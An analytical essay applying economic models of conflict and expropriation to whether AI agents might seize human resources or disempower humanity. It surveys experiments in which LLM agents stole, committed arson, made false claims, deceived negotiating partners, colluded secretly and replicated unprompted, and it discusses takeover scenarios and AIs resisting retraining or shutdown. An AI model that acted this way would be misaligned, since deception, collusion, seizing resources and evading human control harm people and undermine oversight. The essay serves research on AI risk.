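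A positive expected income may still be too small to live on. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argues that anarchy lasts only if $m$ is low enough and incomes stay above what the contestants need to survive. Otherwise it gives way to formless disorder, which he calls "amorphy", or to a more organized system such as a hierarchy. If the weaker side in the table needs 0.05 units to survive, its expected income is enough when $m = 1$ but not when $m = 3$.

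### Being productive can reduce an agent's share

Unlike in the land example, productivity does not protect an agent here. Suppose both agents have one unit of resources and $m = 1$, but agent 1 can make four units of butter from each unit of resources while agent 2 can make only one. Agent 1 gives up more butter for every gun, so it makes only 0.42 guns to agent 2's 0.83 and wins a third of the time.

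| Agent 1's productivity | Total butter | Agent 1's expected income | Agent 2's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

Agent 1 is better off than before, but agent 2 gets most of the gain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect this with the kings, lords and knights who lived well for much of history because they specialized in violence. It may be worth keeping a productive agent alive and at work, but that agent can still lose most of what it produces.

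An unequal relationship of this kind need not involve fighting. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, finds that agents without property rights can cooperate even if they meet only once, though one may dominate the other. According to Jung, they cooperate only if what each agent does has little effect on the odds of winning.

### The price of a fight

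Fighting usually destroys things, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Suppose the weaker side has a 10 percent chance of winning and a fight would destroy a fifth of the butter. The weaker side can expect 8 percent of the original total from a fight, and the stronger side 72 percent. Both would therefore prefer any settlement that gives the weaker side between 8 and 28 percent to a fight.

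If the two sides split the savings from not fighting equally, the weaker side gets 18 percent. It would get slightly more than 10 percent even if it had almost no chance of winning. This assumes that defeating an almost helpless opponent would still destroy a fifth of everything, and that the opponent can bargain for half of the savings. If the stronger side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it needs to offer only slightly more than the weaker side could expect from a fight.

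Garfinkel and Skaperdas give other reasons to settle. Most people dislike large risks, and a victor may end up with land but too few people to work it. Both sides still arm beforehand, because guns determine what each can demand.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a side that cares enough about the future may choose to fight, even though both sides know the odds and would gain in the short run from settling. A settlement has to be renegotiated as circumstances change, while a victory may weaken the opponent for good.

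The weak can also make themselves harder to rob. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and look for conditions under which nobody invests in offensive weapons and property is fully secure.

Suppose a weak agent with one unit of resources spends $D$ on walls and turns the rest into goods. An attacker then decides how much of its own wealth, $G$, to spend on weapons, and takes the share

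$$\frac{G}{G + \theta D}$$

of the goods, where $\theta$ is the effectiveness of walls relative to weapons. The first small amount spent on weapons brings in $(1-D)/(\theta D)$ times its cost, and later amounts bring in less. Attack is therefore unprofitable if

$$D \ge \frac{1}{1+\theta}.$$

| Effectiveness of walls, $\theta$ | Weak agent's best spending on walls | What it keeps | Does the attacker attack? |
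|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Yes |

The attacker's total wealth does not appear in the condition. Whether rich or poor, an attacker leaves a well-defended agent alone because the weapons would cost more than the loot is worth. Being small is therefore not necessarily dangerous in itself, but a large gap in technology is, because better weapons for the attacker lower $\theta$. The protection also disappears if the attacker already has weapons built for another purpose and can use them at no extra cost.

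Already holding something may also help the weak. Houba and Luttens describe a model by Catherine Hafer (2006) in which a bias towards existing landholders develops over time, even though attackers and defenders have the same technology and everyone starts in the same position. This bias helps only those weak agents who hold land.

### The bandit who stays

A robber who expects to return has reason to leave his victims able to produce. The economist Mancur Olson contrasted roving bandits, who take what they can and move on, with a stationary bandit, who monopolizes theft in one place and turns it into regular taxation. People who expect to lose everything to a roving bandit have little reason to produce, so both they and the bandit can be better off if he settles down.

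Suppose a farmer grows 100 sacks of grain when there is no tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces the harvest by one sack. At a tax rate of 80 percent, the farmer grows 20 sacks and the ruler gets 16. The ruler does best at 50 percent, where the harvest is 50 sacks and the ruler and farmer get 25 each.

The farmer keeps 25 sacks because farmers produce less when the ruler takes more. If each percentage point of tax reduced the harvest by only half a sack, the ruler would do best to tax at 100 percent and collect the whole harvest of 50. The ruler's self-interest therefore gives much less protection to a farmer who can't refuse to work, or who will work for very little, however productive that farmer is.

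Taxing is the better choice only if the ruler also expects to stay in power. If it could sell the farmer's tools and seed for 100 sacks, ending production, it would do better to tax only if it expected to tax at least four more harvests, ignoring interest. A ruler who expects to lose power next year therefore takes everything, as a roving bandit does.

In *Proprietary Public Finance*, Skaperdas (2011) considers a state owned by a ruler who maximizes tax revenue minus the costs of governing, which he treats as a useful description of many states that have existed. Konrad and Skaperdas find that competition between such rulers need not help their subjects. In their model, lords compete to provide protection. This competition uses up everything people save by protecting themselves collectively, and may leave them worse off than with no state at all. People would do best under self-government,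 but it has trouble surviving.

### When the taker can use the asset better

The ruler also has the option of taking the land and farming it by other means. Let $T$ be what it collects each year by leaving the farmer in place, $a$ what the land would yield in its own hands after running costs, and $c$ the yearly equivalent of the cost of evicting the farmer. The ruler leaves the farmer alone if

$$T + c > a.$$

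In the tax example, $T$ is 25. If eviction is free, the ruler takes the land whenever it can get more than 25 sacks from it, so the farmer is safe only if able to grow about four times as much as the ruler. If eviction costs the equivalent of 10 sacks a year, the ruler takes the land only if it can get more than 35.

Suppose the ruler could get 40 sacks by evicting the farmer. It does so, although the farmer was growing 50 under the tax and could have grown 100 without it. A fixed rent would avoid this waste. If the farmer owed 45 sacks whatever the harvest, he would have no reason to grow less than 100, and would keep 55. According to *Efficient Plunder*, stronger and weaker parties can both gain from such deals when they can enforce contracts and the costs of making them are low. Here the farmer needs assurance that the ruler won't take the other 55 sacks after the harvest, and a weak agent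 may have no way to get that assurance.

If the ruler could get 120 sacks from the land, even a fixed rent equal to the farmer's entire harvest would be less. Moving the land to the ruler would raise total output. A market would also tend to move it, but the ruler would have to pay the farmer for it. Without property rights, the farmer loses the land and gets nothing. This can happen even if the farmer works as well as ever, because $a$ may rise when the ruler finds a better way to use the land.

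## Which of the models' assumptions fit humans and AI agents

An AI agent that could use human resources for its own purposes is in much the same position as a ruler who finds a better use for a farmer's land. Apart from Gans's work, the literature on jungle and pillage models does not cover AI, so applying its results to AI agents is an inference. Whether that inference holds depends on who the players are, what makes them powerful, how much they want, whether they can ally, and how fast their strength changes.

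### One agent or many?

An AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, and the theory doesn't settle whether the copies count as one agent or thousands. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, counts all copies that work toward the same goal as one AI.

How much humans keep can depend on whether AI agents count as one agent or several. Suppose power is wealth, two AI agents hold $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$, and humans hold the other $\tfrac14$. The humans are safe because the smaller AI expects to be the next victim if it helps to rob them. But if the two AIs are copies with a common goal, neither has anything to fear from the other, so they act as a single agent with $\tfrac34$ of the wealth and take the humans' share.

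Copies of an AI agent don't automatically share a goal, since different users may give them different ones. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether similarity alone makes large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, cooperate. Nine LLMs played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all but the oldest model defected nearly every time. The researchers also tested the models after giving each one a score for its similarity to its opponent. Six models never cooperated at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, with most of the increase coming below 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level.

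The models' written reasoning was mostly selfish. Many argued that a similar opponent would make the same choice, so cooperating would bring them the higher payoff. This argument weakens as the group grows. Suppose each of $n$ agents thinks that any other agent would copy its change of strategy with probability $b$. Kundu and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, an agent's payoff falls short of the best it could get if everyone acted alike by at most a fraction

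$$1 - b^{\,n-1}$$

of the range of its possible payoffs. With $b = 0.95$, this is 5 percent for two agents and over 99 percent for 101 agents, so the guarantee is then almost worthless. In their experiments, too, cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied copies that could not communicate but knew they were playing against the same model. The two most advanced of the 13 models usually did better than a Nash equilibrium, the standard benchmark, in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Several smaller models did very badly when the copies had to choose different actions, because they tended to choose the same one. Most of the smaller models also did poorly in teams, but the researchers did not test the two advanced models in teams. Copies planning a robbery might have similar trouble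 dividing up the roles, though a single message between them could solve it.

### Humans with AI on their side

A person who directs AI systems can use their power, so the players may be teams of humans and AIs. This can reverse a model's prediction about who is excluded. In the model of ruling coalitions by Acemoglu and colleagues, suppose that excluding others takes more than half of the total power, and that there are three groups of people with power 0.1 each and three AIs with powers 2.9, 3.9 and 4.9. If all six act separately, the AIs form the ruling coalition and exclude the people. If each group of people instead teams up with a different AI, the teams have powers 3, 4 and 5, and all of them stay in the coalition. No two teams will exclude the third, because the stronger of the two could then exclude the weaker.

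| Players | Powers | Ruling coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams, each with one group and one AI | 3, 4, 5 | All three teams |
| The same groups and AIs, each on its own | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.9, 3.9, 4.9 | The three AIs |
| The three teams and a fourth group with no AI | 3, 4, 5, 0.1 | The three teams |

In the first row, each team needs the other two to stay. In the second, the people and machines are as powerful as in the first, but the AIs no longer act for anyone. The three AIs can hold one another in check without human help, so they eliminate all the humans. In the third, the AIs obey, and the people without an AI lose.

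A contest between humans and AIs may therefore be the wrong one to model. Bales (2024) mentions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of humans might use AI to seize power from everyone else, and treats this separately from a takeover by the AIs themselves. The result could be much the same for people outside that group.

An owner can use an AI agent's power only while the agent obeys. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) told AI agents in a simulated world to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. Three of the eight models always complied, while four complied in only a third of trials. This is weak evidence of disobedience, because agents that entered the zone got only about half as far as those with a safe path, and an agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure. But it suggests that an owner can't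 simply add an AI's strength to their own.

### Wealth, law and capability

If wealth is power, humans start in a very strong position, because people and their institutions own nearly everything, including the AI systems. If intrinsic strength also counts, their wealth may not protect them. In the additive pillage game, AI agents with no wealth and a combined strength above 1 can take everything from humans who own all the wealth but have no strength.

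The power functions have no separate term for legal authority. A title to property protects its owner only if someone enforces it, and the enforcer's strength then counts on the owner's side. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice choose by running across a board of options, and the humans are supposed to obey. The book predicts that the humans will end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could say in advance how or when.

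This is a good argument that a large gap between legal authority and capability won't last by itself. But people design AI systems and try to shape their goals, while the mice had no such influence over the humans. If people succeed, the strongest agents in the city will want to carry out the owners' instructions, so the analogy applies best to AIs whose goals people have failed to shape.

An agent's holdings also differ from its influence. Bales distinguishes people's capacity to build good lives for themselves from humanity's say in where civilisation goes. The economic models mainly track holdings, so they are more informative about the capacity to build good lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their say in where civilisation goes. This can happen in a jungle economy if the strong already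 have all they want. In a pillage game, where everyone always wants more, a group with no power can keep its wealth only while stronger agents hold one another back.

### When nobody needs human work

Humans could lose influence gradually, without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a scenario in which labour's share of income falls toward zero as AI takes over more work. People may still receive money from investments, welfare payments or a basic income, so they needn't become poorer. But AI systems make more and more economic decisions, and eventually nearly all production may serve AI operations.

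The stationary bandit model shows why this could matter even to people who stay rich for a while. The ruler leaves a farmer on the land as long as the revenue from him, $T$, plus the cost of evicting him, $c$, exceeds what the land would yield without him, $a$. With $T = 25$, $c = 10$ and $a = 20$, the farmer stays. If his work becomes almost worthless and $T$ falls to 2, the ruler gains by evicting him, even though $a$ has not changed. Automated policing might also lower $c$.

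*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares this future with states that live on oil revenue. Such states don't depend on their citizens' work, so they have less reason to look after them. The paper states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still provide for them, perhaps because it fears revolt or needs soldiers and officials. It would have less reason to do so if machines did those jobs too.

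Dependence on AI need not go this far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The jungle and pillage models don't represent delegation; in them, an agent either holds something or has lost it to someone stronger.

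### How much would an AI agent take?

One hopeful view is that a powerful AI would lose almost nothing by sparing humans. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would gain very little by taking Earth's share too. Even a slight concern for humans could outweigh that gain.

The opposing view is that an agent with open-ended goals has no reason to stop taking resources. In a jungle economy, an agent takes anything that would benefit it even slightly. Even if an AI would give up little by sparing humans, it would still need some reason to spare them, such as concern for them or the effort of taking what they have. It would also give up more by sparing them before it can collect resources from elsewhere, because until then Earth is nearly everything it can reach.

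Bales sets out the argument that AIs might be hard to satisfy because money and other forms of power are useful for almost any goal, and more of them usually helps more. But he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps of this argument and partly because he expects people to take precautions.

In one of Masumori and Ikegami's simulations, AI agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. These are old models, and exploring is not the same as taking, so the result mainly shows that different models can behave differently in the same environment.

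A limit on how much each AI agent can use protects humans only if something also limits the number of agents. Suppose there are 1,000 units of a resource, humans can use 10, and each AI agent is stronger than the humans but can use only 1. Under the jungle rule, humans get all they can use if there are 500 AI agents, 5 units if there are 995, and nothing if there are 1,000. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's simulations, agents running on GPT-4o-mini could spend energy to create offspring. Nobody told them to do so, but they did, and their numbers grew exponentially.

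### Sharing, stealing and making deals

Experiments in which AI agents share, steal or ally give very mixed results. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. They could also give each other credits and vote on new rules, and they died if they ran out of energy. In four of the towns, all the agents ran on the same AI model, with a different model in each town. The fifth town had agents running on each of the four models.

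| AI model | Agents alive at the end | Thefts, assaults and arson | Verified false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Many | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 237 | 7 |

None of the three towns with survivors came close to the tyranny that is stable in many pillage games. Inequality among the survivors was moderate, with Gini coefficients between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 would mean one agent had everything. Agents also had trouble completing corrupt bargains. Those in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two vote trades went through across all five towns, and one recipient returned the payment.

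How often agents broke the rules also depended on which agents they lived with. Grok agents broke them in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town and used cheaper AI models, so the table is not a reliable ranking. They also recommend that software block forbidden actions. An assumption of the economic models would then no longer hold, because an agent that was stronger at other tasks still couldn't take what the software protects unless it could get around the block.

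Extreme scarcity made some agents more violent. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, two Gemini models in 50 percent, and the other five models never. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent. These percentages are consistent with only six trials per model.

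An agent's instructions also affect whether it helps others. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small AI models answered exam questions to earn energy, which they used up by generating text. Agents told to maximise the group's energy gave some of their own to revive others, and occasionally shut down as a result. Agents rarely chose sabotage in a variant that allowed it.

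An alliance against a third party requires the allies to trust each other. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a four-player game of conquest, where players could negotiate in private but nothing enforced their deals. AI agents kept about 70 percent of their agreements and humans 65 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI agents sent a deceptive message in 20 percent of their negotiations. Alliances were valuable, since AI agents barred from negotiating won 12 percent of games instead of 22 percent. Humans won 41.5 percent of their games against three AI opponents, about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did from the same starting positions.

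Many AI agents will also join a secret alliance. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered players in four-player games a private channel or secret hints to share with one partner, and told them this was unfair to the others. Ten of twelve AI models accepted at least 98 percent of the time. The other two refused, but often accepted when the offer used neutral wording. The partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret hints but nearly always invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused, so only 3 percent of its invitations led to an alliance.

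Some older AI models had trouble forming lasting groups. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested agents running on models such as GPT-4. With ordinary instructions, 42 percent of cases ended in a grouping that no single agent preferred to leave, compared with 73 percent with instructions designed for the task.

It would be a mistake to fill the gaps in the evidence about AI agents with evidence about people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), most AI models contributed about as much as humans in the first round of a shared project, but their behaviour then diverged from that of humans. Letting members pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them for four of the nine AI models for which a comparison was possible. Several of the stable allocations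 in pillage games depend on agents responding sensibly to threats, which the AI groups often failed to do.

Outside such games, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found about 1,200 AI agents coordinating on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. These agents shared an objective, so the case does not show that rivals could agree on how to divide what they took.

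Rival AIs might solve that problem if they could make promises they could not break. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a new AI to represent them both. Such promises would remove the fear of betrayal that protects the humans in the example with holdings of $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$.

No experiment described here tested this kind of verification. Kundu and colleagues found that two AI models cooperated more in response to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent that trusts such a signal is easy to cheat, so current AI agents may trust each other too readily.

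### When one side's strength grows quickly

Most of the models treat intrinsic strength as fixed and known to everyone, but the strength of AI agents may change as AI improves. Bales describes two ways AI progress could speed up. AI tools could help people build better AI, and profits from AI could pay for more research. Diminishing returns might slow both.

Suppose humans act as one, own all the wealth and have no intrinsic strength, so their power is 1. AI agents own nothing, and their combined strength starts at 0.1 and doubles every year:

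$$0.1, \quad 0.2, \quad 0.4, \quad 0.8, \quad 1.6.$$

For the first three years, nobody can overturn the humans' ownership, so the allocation is in the core. In the fourth year, the AI agents can take everything. A calculation based on the strengths in any one earlier year would not have predicted this.

The humans can't prevent this by striking first within the game, because the AI agents have no wealth to lose and nobody can seize their strength. The humans would have to stop that strength from growing or keep it on their side. A promise by the AI agents in the third year to leave humans alone would not help unless something still bound them in the fourth. Fearon's disputes over territory raise a similar problem, except that the weaker side in those disputes makes its rival stronger by giving something up, while the AI agents grow stronger even if humans concede nothing.

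Fast growth also makes it harder to know who is stronger, so the two sides may fight, whereas in the basic models the weaker one gives way. If humans rely on last year's estimate, they may resist when they can no longer win. AI agents that overestimate their own strength may attack too early.

Growth can also end the protection that humans get from a close rivalry between AIs. Suppose that in the ruling coalition with powers 5.05, 5 and 0.1, the two strong members are AIs and the weak member is a group of humans. If the first AI becomes 2 percent stronger, its power rises to 5.15, which is more than the other two members' combined 5.1, and it eliminates both.

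## Would AI agents keep humans inside a shared system of property?

AI agents that could take everything humans own might still choose not to. If they own things and trade with one another, they need secure property too, and robbing humans could damage the system they rely on. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to obey the law. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans, humans could live comfortably on what they owned.

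Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (January 2026) turns this idea into a proposal. Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, wants AIs to be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts. They would then have something to lose if property became insecure. His argument doesn't require human work to be worth anything, since humans could live entirely off land and shares.

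### The fear of being next

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he estimates at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, or about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska. The 49 states have the votes to change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property. People elsewhere would fear being next and would work and invest less.

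In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Daniel Filan doubted that the Alaskan example applies, because Alaskans do useful work and could resist, while the humans in Assadi's future produce nothing. Assadi pointed to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the country needed, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of taking property from owners who don't work.

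Robbing humans wouldn't have to cause a collapse to be a mistake, though. Suppose humans own a share $h$ of all wealth, AIs own the rest, and wealth earns the same return whoever holds it. If AIs take the humans' share, and the loss of confidence costs them a fraction $d$ of their previous income, they end up worse off when

$$d > \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

If humans own half of everything, no loss of confidence is large enough to outweigh the gain. If they own 10 percent, a loss of just over 11 percent is enough, and if they own 1 percent, just over 1 percent is enough. So this protection is weakest while humans still own most things, which may also be when AIs depend most on human work.

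The incentives are different for a single AI that robs humans, because it keeps what it takes while the other AIs bear most of the damage. Suppose 100 equally rich AIs own 99 percent of all wealth and humans own the other 1 percent. An AI that could take everything humans own would end up slightly richer even if it lost everything else it had. Fear of a general collapse won't restrain this AI unless the others punish it.

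Filan raised a related worry. Each AI might have only a 0.5 percent chance of robbing humans, but after the first robbery the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs act independently, the chance that at least one robs humans is 39 percent. Assadi found this concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. But each AI might leave the policing to the others, as the players in Boyce and Bruner's model do.

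### Owners who have nothing to offer

AIs could also try to limit the damage by robbing only those who do no useful work. Filan suggested that AIs with jobs would then have no reason to worry. Assadi replied with an example in which humans are the least capable group, followed by A, B and C AIs in rising order of ability. The A AIs may be useful today, but better models will eventually replace them, and they will then live on their savings as humans do. They therefore have good reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob those who do no useful work.

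This is a good reply as long as AIs expect further progress. But suppose they will one day reach a design that nobody can improve on. AIs of that design will never become obsolete, so they won't have this reason to spare obsolete agents. The generation before them can foresee that its successors will rob it whether or not it spares humans, so it gains nothing by sparing them. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. This backward reasoning fails if nobody knows which generation will be the last, so the reply is stronger when the end of progress is distant and uncertain.

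Assadi had another answer for AIs that never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that these AIs, the strongest, do 60 percent of all work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. Assadi said the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages if the strongest robbed the humans. Filan pointed out that the strongest could destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might threaten to wreck those computers first. Filan doubted that valuable computers would stay easy to destroy, and they left that question open. Assadi also expected small, cheap models to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so the strongest AIs would have to replace any they destroyed.

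### A line that no AI can fall behind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and likewise an AI that robbed humans needn't alarm other AIs. They would all prefer this to slow and much less capable creatures owning most of the Earth.

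This objection is harder to answer than the one about useless owners. Any AI might become obsolete, which gives it a reason to protect useless owners, but it will never become human. A rule that protects only AIs from robbery leaves each of them as safe as before, provided they all believe that the rule will not change.

Slavery in the United States offers some evidence that such a line can last. It persisted for generations while white people's property remained secure. Slaveholders did not expect the law that let them own other people to be turned against them, and white Americans kept investing.

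But a group that excludes outsiders can later exclude some of its own members. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it also targeted Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. After robbing humans, AIs might likewise start to distinguish between newer and older models, or between those with and without some ability.

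Assadi also asks why a conflict would set all AIs against all humans, when mixed coalitions are possible. People have made the same point in online debates about AI risk. Similarity can help groups find allies, but it doesn't determine who those allies will be. Germany fought Britain in the Second World War and allied with Japan, although it had more in common with Britain.

AIs may have a more practical reason to leave humans out. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could join AIs in inspecting each other's minds or building a new AI that all of them trust, because people couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one meant to cheat them. Assadi replies that neural networks are hard to read even for AIs, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He adds that less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect the design. If those parties included some AIs, a system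 open only to those who can verify one another would exclude these AIs as well as humans, so these AIs would have reason to fear being left out after humans were.

### Mice, pigs and ice cream

Humans can understand an offer and keep a bargain, unlike the mice that legally own a city in *If Anyone Builds It*. Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals because animals lack these abilities. If ants could follow instructions and accept wages, people might hire them to clean pipes.

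Filan worried that advanced AIs would see humans much as humans see ants, because people couldn't understand the AIs' more complex arrangements. Assadi replied with the example of Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't rob him. Parties that start out under the same law can keep to the parts of it that both understand.

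The comparison with Amazon shows that a large gap in ability needn't lead to robbery. However, Amazon faces courts and police stronger than it is. Humans would have similar protection only if some of the strongest agents enforced humans' rights.

Pigs are a harder case for Assadi's argument. Filan observed that if the fear of setting a bad example were powerful, people might stop killing pigs in the hope that AIs would later spare people. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, while AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs may follow. He added that animals don't respect a rule against killing either. Filan noted that even most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian. This suggests that an agent can foresee much stronger successors and still not change how it treats the weak, though many of these people may doubt that AIs would follow their example. Assadi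 said the argument might be a reason for him to become vegetarian again.

### What conquerors took

Some writers on AI risk point to technologically advanced societies that conquered others and took what they had. Assadi told Filan that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. According to one account, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

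These cases are only partly reassuring. The Mongols spared farmers who could pay taxes, and the Spanish and British needed local rulers to help them govern. All three behaved like Olson's stationary bandit, so we can learn little from them about how conquerors would treat people whose work was worthless.

The treatment of the Cherokees is closer to what Assadi needs to explain. Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged them to adopt more intensive farming, which requires less land, so that it could acquire the rest. Andrew Jackson's policy of removal then broke the treaties and forced them west. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other Native American nations less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse. But the United States still gained a vast amount of land, and the removals did not make white landowners doubt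 their own titles. Jefferson's approach is also a warning, because the Cherokees would still have lost most of their land under it.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. In the early nineteenth century, British colonists killed many of its people and removed most of the survivors to a smaller island, where many died. Assadi attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system, and says there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

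That last claim is doubtful. In 1846, survivors petitioned Queen Victoria about an agreement under which they had given up their country, and said they had kept their side of it. Aboriginal Tasmanians still live on the island, though Assadi describes them as practically extinct. The colonists could negotiate with the Tasmanians, but had little reason to keep their promises once the Tasmanians could no longer resist.

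From this history, Assadi concludes that humans are in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears suddenly. His argument assumes that many kinds of AI will develop gradually within the human economy and won't coordinate perfectly. He puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. He expected gradual progress partly because the best models couldn't yet replace junior programmers, but that evidence quickly became outdated.

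*If Anyone Builds It* leaves open whether several comparable AIs will exist, since one might gain a decisive lead or several might merge. Assadi, who supports AI property rights, agrees that they would do little to stop a single AI that needed nobody else. He guessed, in conversation with Filan, that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be about 5 to 10 percent with these rights and perhaps twice that without them.

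### Peace through repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have contract and property rights, but they rely on trade between humans and AIs. They start with a game in which the law treats AIs as property. Humans can attack AIs by shutting them down or retraining them, and AIs can attack humans. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
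|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A law protecting AIs from deletion doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose the law gives AIs a payoff of 1,500 when they submit to human control and leaves humans with 3,500. AIs would then rather submit than fight a war that would give them 1,000, and humans would rather control AIs than leave them alone and get 3,000. But if control was worth only 3,999 to humans before the law, no transfer works, because AIs would need more than 1,000 to submit, which would leave humans with less than 3,000.

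Contracts can increase the total wealth of humans and AIs. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 units from every trade, much less than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking.

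The result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally require more rounds. But if the value of trade falls by 0.1 percent each round, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. The discount has to be below 0.06 percent per round. That limit is easy to meet if the two sides trade every day, since it allows a discount of almost 20 percent a year, but not if they trade once a year.

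Peace also breaks down if both sides know when human work will lose its value. Once fewer than 1,667 rounds remain, each side can gain more from a surprise attack than from the remaining trade. Each then wants to attack before the other does, so the conflict moves earlier, step by step, until it comes at the start. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that trade has no fixed end.

Humans must also keep having something to sell. Selling resources to AIs helps only until the AIs have bought the ones they want, so Salib and Goldstein's long-run argument depends on human labour. They argue that this labour may stay valuable even if AIs are better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own taxes in half an hour, but she still gains by paying an accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI that is short of computer chips might similarly pay humans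 to maintain its servers.

The outcome then depends on which resources AIs are short of. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy is scarce, an AI that uses it more efficiently than humans has reason to do the work itself and take humans' share of the energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could then starve.

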